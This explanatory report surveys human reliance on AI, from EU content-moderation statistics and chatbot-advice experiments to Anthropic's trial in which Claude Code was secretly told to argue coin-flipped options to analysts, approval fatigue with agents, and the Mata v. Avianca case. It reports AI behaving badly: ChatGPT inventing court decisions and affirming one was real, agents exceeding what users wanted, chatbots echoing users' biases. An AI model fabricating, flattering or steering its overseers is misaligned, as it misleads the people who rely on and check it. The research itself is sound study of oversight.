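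This rule applies to complaints, so a machine can still make the original decision alone. Article 20 also doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend or what they must look at. Someone who agreed with the classifier's result after three seconds might satisfy the rule's wording without providing much of a check.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. The right to complain evidently matters, but the reversal rate doesn't show the overall error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right.

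In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, in which 367 platforms explained their moderation decisions. It listed 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. That figure depends on how each company describes its own decisions, and it is not a figure for social media, because most of the statements concern listings on shopping services.

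*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the reports that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its rules, but the database contained only about 170,000.

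Bluesky, a smaller network, publishes the labels it puts on posts but not how it decides on them, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) uses the delay before a label appears as a clue to whether a person was involved. A label that appears within seconds was probably applied by software, but a long delay is harder to interpret because a post may wait for hours before software checks it.

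The act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged. The first row gives the figures for the invented classifier at its lower threshold, and the other rows give the platforms' own figures, collected by Trujillo and colleagues.

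| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 98.9% | 47.6% | 90% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's accuracy is the same as the invented classifier's, but its reported recall means that its system found only 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 per cent even though its system missed almost half of the violations. Facebook also reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules in those six months. Even at a precision of 96 per cent, nearly seven million of them would have been wrong.

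The figures are hard to compare because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could have experts re-examine a random sample of posts, or it could count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate. The law also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so they can't be shown to have missed one.

### Outside review

Users who disagree with a platform's decision can also go to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The platform has to consider their rulings in good faith but doesn't have to follow them.

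One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could examine the disputed content in only 2,907 of these cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of those. It disagreed with 52 per cent of decisions to remove content and 63 per cent of decisions to leave it up. Platforms therefore made mistakes in both directions, at least in the cases that people cared enough to pursue.

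In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these cases involved suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users had asked the centre to review a suspension, but it could examine the content in fewer than 150 of those cases, and it overturned about a third of the suspensions it examined. The other users may have formally won without anyone outside the platform looking at what they had posted. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped users whom Meta had wrongly accused of sharing it.

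Winning a dispute doesn't always restore an account. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled the disputed content as another body, User Rights, had recommended in almost 90 per cent of cases, whereas Meta's platforms did so in around 13 per cent. Two of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, although these figures don't make it look very successful.

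### The case for automation

People could not do this work alone. The 3.8 billion statements in the EU database amount to about 21 million a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each decision, the platforms would need about 22,000 reviewers working eight hours every day just to review the content that ended up restricted, and many more to find it. The Oversight Board, which has often criticised Meta's software, accepts that automation is essential for detecting possible violations.

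Some moderation decisions also have to be quick, because a fake nude image, for example, harms its subject as people view and share it, and a correct decision the next day may come too late. In such cases it can be sensible for software to hide a post at once and for a person to check it afterwards, provided that the check actually happens and a wrongly hidden post leaves no mark on the user's account.

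Human moderators are also inconsistent. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) write in *Venire* that moderators of online communities disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates", and describe a program they built to predict which cases will divide a team and send those to a panel. A single classifier treats identical posts alike, which is fairer when it is right. When it is wrong, it repeats the mistake for everyone who posts the same thing, as it did with the cartoon, which at least some human reviewers would probably have left up.

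The strongest argument for automating content moderation may be the harm the work does to moderators. They can spend their days looking at violence and child abuse, often as poorly paid contractors. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) cites interviews with 16 Reddit moderators, who said that an automated tool had spared them menial tasks and emotional strain. They also had to keep updating it, and sometimes couldn't tell why it had acted. If a platform wants a person to check every removal, someone has to look at all the removed material. This is a good reason to reserve human review for cases where judgement is likely to change the result, and to let software deal with exact copies of known abuse.

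### Replacing reviewers with language models

Companies are now giving language models decisions that people used to make. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from June, says models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review that year. Meta planned to cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90 per cent by the end of 2026. People still usually handled appeals.

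TikTok has cut its moderation staff as well. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported layoffs in Asia and Europe in July. In August TikTok announced that it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed moderators are fighting back. Not all of the lost jobs have gone to machines, as *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) found that TikTok and Meta were also moving some of the work elsewhere.

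Some Meta employees say the change has gone badly. They told the Guardian that the company had cut some teams by half or two-thirds, and that the AI removed posts it should have left up, especially in languages other than English. One employee quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, says it has become "so much more difficult" to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. Meta rejects this account and says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and found 10 per cent more violations.

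Both accounts could be true, because results could improve by 13 per cent on average and still be much worse in a language that few of the test posts used. The result also depends on how Meta decided which answers were right. If the experts who set those answers had seen the model's verdicts, they may have moved towards the model's view, as Schroeder's workers did. The comparison covers only the first decision, and a worse first decision does less damage if a user can quickly reach someone who will correct it.

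When a model replaces the first human reviewer, the risk of automation bias moves to the appeals staff. They see only the cases that users contest, and may have less time for each one if the company cuts their teams too. The model they review may also have learned from people like them. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta trained its own model on human moderators' decisions. As those moderators leave, the company will have fewer new human decisions to train on, and a larger share of them will come from people who saw the model's answer first.

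## Advice from generative AI

A company can check a sample of the posts its classifier flags to find out how often a given score is wrong. Chatbot users rarely see an error rate. The chatbot answers in sentences, usually with reasons, and its wrong answers often sound as confident as its right ones.

### What changes when the advice is prose

A single error rate for a chatbot would mean little, because people ask chatbots about almost anything. A credit score predicts one thing, so a bank that has followed 10,000 scores knows roughly how far to trust the next. But someone who has had good tax advice from a chatbot has learned little about how far to trust its advice on drug doses. The difficulty of a question is also a poor guide to whether the answer will be right, since generative AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard.

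In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had tried to draw. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each one it got right.

The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. At that prize, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth $0.45 a turn, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. Between one failure and five, bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. People may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions and doubted their own skill, but if that had lowered every bid by the same proportion, the average bid after five failures would have been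 about $0.15. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, because trust changed much less than ability did.

Failures on easy diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, but they did have a larger effect on questionnaire answers about how useful people expected AI to be. Evidently, watching a tool fail can affect what people say about it differently from what they will pay for it.

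A chatbot also responds to what its user already believes. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) describes simulated consultations based on 1,273 medical exam questions. All six language models tested became markedly less accurate when the simulated patients showed cognitive biases, although ordinary conversation made little difference. If a man with chest pain tells a chatbot he is sure it's indigestion and the chatbot agrees, he may take this as a second opinion even though it partly reflects his own. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence.

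Fluent prose probably makes automation bias worse, but Sánchez found no study in medicine that tested this directly. A good test would give some people a wrong answer as a bare score and others the same answer with a paragraph of reasons.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested chatbot advice on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost €11 together and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen, many people first think the pen costs €1, but it costs €0.50.

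Each person answered seven puzzles. Those with access to GPT-4o could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom had no chatbot.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
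| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning about the problem. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where people use a tool for part of the work but keep thinking.

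Following a wrong answer is a commission error, but "surrender" also describes the person's thinking, which Shaw and Nave inferred from the answers. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73 per cent of the time, and every such case was counted as surrender. That count would include people who had already reached the same wrong answer on their own. This may have happened often, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

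The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it did better on average, answering about 51 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so people would gain on these puzzles from a chatbot that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. That threshold would be higher for a task that people do well alone, because right advice would add little and wrong advice could do more damage. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" when the machine is better than the person.

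People who said they trusted AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers.

In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the countdown reduced accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Participants with the countdown consulted the chatbot on 50 per cent of the other puzzles, compared with 54 per cent for those without it. Among those who consulted it at least twice, participants with the countdown got 71 per cent right when the chatbot's advice was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent without the countdown. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer,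 so the countdown's effect is not all due to worse judgment.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and these participants learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
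| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when people consulted the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People rejected wrong advice twice as often when Shaw and Nave offered them money and feedback, whereas the small and uncertain bonus in Beck's experiment had no meaningful effect. Shaw and Nave offered the money and feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

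The reward and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles without AI. People who can solve more puzzles themselves reject more wrong answers, but they also have more right answers to lose. Wrong advice lowered people's scores, compared with working alone, by about 12 points without the reward and feedback and by about 19 points with them. The increase may be chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the reward and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

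### Doctors and planted errors

Puzzles like these are unfamiliar to most people, and wrong answers have few consequences. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors on their own subject in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

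Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

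Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked the diagnostic reasoning. They looked at the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
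| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the three with planted errors. The unadjusted difference of 14.4 points in leading diagnoses would then be about 29 points on those cases, and the doctors would still have got about 62 per cent of them right. Some presumably noticed the errors, and others never looked at the advice.

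The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of those 29 points may be the loss of useful help rather than harm from bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people scored 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 14 points lower than people working alone. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. The same researchers later tested a warning nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

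### Doctors who did not copy the chatbot

An earlier trial seemed to show the opposite problem. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour in late 2023 to diagnose up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. Their median score was 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

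The doctors used the model, so they could apparently have gained a great deal by copying its answers. Under-reliance is one explanation for why they didn't. But the researchers had given GPT-4 each case with a carefully refined prompt, whereas the doctors wrote their own questions and may never have seen answers as good. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the recommendations were ready to read, which may be one reason their quality made such a difference.

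Later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance and recent work suggesting that AI training or a more collaborative way of working may bring larger benefits.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for copying in real clinics. Their trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients or their carers at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

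The researchers then tried to train a program to tell from a specialist's notes whether the consultation had included such a report, but it did little better than guessing. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

The trial is good evidence that the reports did not noticeably change what doctors recorded, but weaker evidence that doctors checked them. The specialists read each report for an average of 15 seconds. Their notes agreed with its diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases, and disagreed with the report on history, diagnosis and tests in fewer than 6 per cent. Many of the remaining notes were blank. Agreement doesn't show that a doctor checked the report, because a doctor who copies a correct diagnosis writes the same thing as one who works it out independently. The researchers planted no errors, which would have been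 hard to justify with real patients, so the trial can't show how often the specialists would have caught one.

The trial measured a 29 per cent reduction in the length of consultations with patients who had used the chatbot alone. The improvements in communication and coordination were self-reported by patients and doctors who knew whether the chatbot had been involved.

### Explanations that persuade

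The justification a chatbot gives for its answer need not describe how the model reached it, so it may not help people catch mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through intermediate text that made no sense to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. An official who asks a chatbot why it recommended a refusal may therefore get a plausible argument for the refusal rather than an account of what caused the recommendation.

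Palod and colleagues asked 125 people who had finished secondary school to judge answers to Indian engineering entrance questions, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the researchers' published accuracy figures.

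| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues found that full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about two. People who saw full reasoning judged 60 per cent of the answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. These results support a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Two-sided arguments were the only format that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers in this sample, but with 25 people in each group even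 that difference could be chance. A user who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong answer would still do better to ask for the case against it.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested AI explanations on people who could judge the evidence themselves. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description. Some radiologists had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

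Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument scored 12 points higher than those without AI, whereas the smaller gains from the other two formats could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists to notice GPT-4's errors. However, GPT-4 was also more accurate in that format, with the right answer in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the plain diagnosis and 65 per cent for the first item on the list.

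The researchers still found an advantage for step-by-step arguments after adjusting for this statistically. The advantage disappeared when they included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases where the format might have mattered most. The radiologists' responses to wrong diagnoses are more informative, because they repeated GPT-4's error about 30 per cent of the time with a step-by-step argument and between 25 and 31 per cent of the time with the plain answer. If the reasoning had exposed GPT-4's errors, the radiologists should have repeated them clearly less often when they saw the step-by-step argument.

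The list had the worst result. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a finished list made it seem that someone had already ruled out the alternatives.

### Confidence and unaided skill

Prose advice can also leave something out even when every sentence is right. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. GPT-4 wrote advice for each event, and the researchers deleted one key step from it. In one experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. In another, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people saw it.

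The people randomly assigned to receive advice reported more confidence in the AI and in themselves. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but tended to miss the step that the researchers had removed. This is an omission error, and a long, well-organised answer may make it more likely because nothing in the text looks wrong.

Shaw and Nave's participants also reported higher confidence with the chatbot (77 per cent) than without it (65 per cent), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A colleague or supervisor who uses a person's confidence to decide which work to check could therefore check the wrong cases.

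Relying on a chatbot may make people worse at a task when they do it without one. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an experiment in which, over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real. They were 21 per cent more accurate when a chatbot helped them. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15 percentage points, yet about a quarter said they felt they were improving.

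Bainbridge expected operators to lose skill over years of watching a machine, so a fall this large within a month is striking. But the article describes no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder items might explain some of the decline. The researchers also found that people later did better on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions instead of giving the answer, though this slowed them down at first.

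### Old models and new mistakes

Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and leading models have since become far more capable. The 2024 trial's comparison of doctors with GPT-4 alone is probably the most outdated result. If doctors failed to benefit from a model that scored 92 per cent, they may lose more by ignoring a better one. Agarwal's fact-checking estimates support this, since people could add almost nothing to a frontier model from mid-2026.

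The results of experiments with planted errors depend less on the model's ability, because the researchers decided when it would be wrong. They made it wrong about half the time, much more often than a good current model would be on the same questions. People will probably check a more reliable model less, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, and it may give more convincing reasons for its remaining mistakes.

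## Signing work that an AI produced

Researchers have to know the right answer to plant an error in a chatbot's answer. But professionals also sign work that involves choices on which competent colleagues disagree. When they give such work to an AI agent, the usual assumption is that the agent does the calculations while the expert still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professional data analysts in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post.

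### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The analysts had to work out whether an advice service helped the members of an invented farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of members had joined the service. The board wanted to expand it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and to end it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to make four choices to reach an estimate.

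For each choice, a virtual coin flip determined which of two options the agent would recommend. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option and to back down if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew nothing about this. The table gives the results for each choice, as reported in a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

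| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop per hectare, or crop per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How much each farm counts | All farms equally, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how much they changed after joining, or directly, with adjustments for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Only those that joined, or all members | 81% |

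Both options were defensible each time, but they could lead to opposite advice. Suppose 80 small farms gained 5 per cent from the service, while 20 large farms that grow 80 per cent of the crop gained 1 per cent. If all farms count equally, the average gain is 4.2 per cent, and the board should expand the service. If farms are weighted by production, the average is 1.8 per cent, and the board should end it.

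Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Some of those matches were luck, because an analyst who ignored the agent would have agreed with the coin half the time. If the coin determined 72 per cent of the choices, half of the other 28 per cent would match it by chance, for a total of 72 + 14 = 86 per cent. Herdağdelen and colleagues also put the agent's effect at 72 percentage points.

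Many analysts had probably not formed an opinion before the agent gave its own. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent made its recommendation before the analyst had taken a position. In the 38 cases where the analyst had stated a preference first, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent argued against two parts of it, the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

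The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the final advice, but it had less influence there. When it favoured expanding the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it opposed expansion. A gap of about this size would appear roughly 7 per cent of the time even if the agent had no influence. By then the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so there was less left to argue about.

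But the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the final advice would therefore have missed the agent's influence on the estimate.

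Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever method gives the most striking result. The delay matters little for the 86 per cent figure, which is too far from 50 for the choice of method to explain the difference. It would have mattered more if the borderline result on the final advice had just passed the test for significance instead of just failing it.

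Another 11 analysts worked without AI. Six of them made serious mistakes in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. The difference in mistakes is unlikely to be due to chance, but these 11 people had chosen to work without AI and may have been less skilled. Still, if the agent prevented even half of the extra mistakes, banning it to protect the analysts' independence would do more harm than good.

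### Hearing only one side

It is hard to call any one choice a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that research on over-reliance normally assumes there is a right answer. Automation bias doesn't fit well either, since the analysts had no gauge or payslip that contradicted the agent. They heard a good argument for a reasonable option and accepted it, as people do with colleagues every day. The trial had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so it can't show that the agent persuaded the analysts more easily than a person would have.

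The coin flips weaken this defence. An analyst who agreed to weight farms by production, because the board cares about total output, would probably have agreed to count them equally if the agent had said that the board serves its members. She had a reason for her choice but no reason to prefer it to the alternative, because she had not heard the case for both. She could have asked about the alternative, but according to Cornelißen, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about other options in 39 per cent of decisions.

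Analysts who work without AI can be arbitrary too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a study in which research teams all analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed. In the paper's own experiment, giving two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief hardly changed their average estimates. An analyst with strong political views might therefore reach a fairer result by following an agent than her own instincts.

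The danger is greater when many people follow the same agent. When it was not told to favour anything, the agent in the analysts' trial made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. Two runs would therefore agree on all five at least 83 per cent of the time (0.91 × 0.91), compared with about 3 per cent for two people choosing at random between two options each time. A board that commissioned two reports produced with the agent might take their agreement as confirmation, although the second had added almost nothing. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warned of such false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

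Readers of the reports also might not be able to tell where the choices came from. When the analysts explained their decisions afterwards, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. They may not have been hiding its role, since the questionnaire asked why they had chosen an option, and people who have accepted an argument usually give it without naming its source. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

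But experts can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations shifted towards the false price to the same extent, but the students admitted its influence while the estate agents largely denied it. Experts' own accounts of how much they relied on AI may therefore be unreliable.

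Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes a better test. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under alternatives. An analyst could justify the choices by repeating the agent's argument, but she couldn't explain how the conclusions might change unless she had tried the alternatives. Four choices with two options each allow only 16 analyses, and an agent that has done one could quickly do the other 15.

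### Approving an agent's requests

The analysts at least had time to read what the agent proposed. Many agents ask permission before they delete a file, run a program or send data, and a user may get dozens of these requests in a day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this arrangement wears down the abilities people need to oversee agents.

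A user who must approve an AI agent's actions wants it to finish her task, but she is also supposed to stop it when it goes wrong, and every refusal delays her own work. After many harmless requests for approval, she stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, gradually loses the skill she would need to spot a bad request.

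Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Companies can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such plans, and users will find it even harder to notice what is missing.

Their paper contains no new data on approvals, and they present the training loop as a possibility. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from people who used AI for ordinary work, not from people who had spent months supervising agents. To the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results, they reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. This reply is persuasive when the agent can delete a database, but less so when it drafts a memo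 that the user can read before sending.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. A careful user might approve even more, so this figure alone does not show that users were rubber-stamping. Suppose five requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A user who judged every request correctly would approve 99.5 per cent, while one who refused 70 at random would approve 93 per cent and stop, on average, only 0.35 of the five dangerous requests. To know whether users are paying attention, one would need the approval rate for the dangerous requests.

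Another Anthropic analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code work without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which doesn't look like a simple decline in oversight. But people who found the agent hard to supervise may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions, which would leave them out of the experienced group.

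Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a second model approve most actions. In the company's tests, that model let through 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It is unclear whether the model does better than a tired person, because nobody tested tired people on the same actions.

Users who want to check an agent's work carefully have to decide which parts to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, also describes such shortcuts and warns that every extra aid to oversight gives the user more to take in.

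Closer supervision seems to improve the quality of the work but reduce how much gets finished. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, but more often produced invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but they finished less. An employer who counts finished tasks would therefore reward the people who more often produced invalid solutions. Because the study had only 20 participants, who decided for themselves how much to delegate, it can't separate the effect of delegation from that of skill.

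### Lawyers and invented citations

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, starts from the principle that researchers remain responsible for work they delegate to AI. Courts apply the same principle to lawyers and can punish those who ignore it.

In the best-known case, the lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a federal court filing that cited six decisions made up by ChatGPT, none of which he had read. His colleague Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research the lawsuit, which Roberto Mata brought against an airline after a serving trolley hit his knee on a flight. LoDuca signed because Schwartz was not licensed to appear in that court. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and received the answer that it was.

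In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have reasonably inquired into its legal basis. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but found bad faith because the lawyers had stood by the court decisions they had cited after the court questioned whether those decisions existed.

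Rule 11, as intended, prevented LoDuca from excusing himself by saying that a colleague had done the research or that a chatbot had misled them both. But although he had signed many documents knowing about the rule, it didn't lead him to check the six cases.

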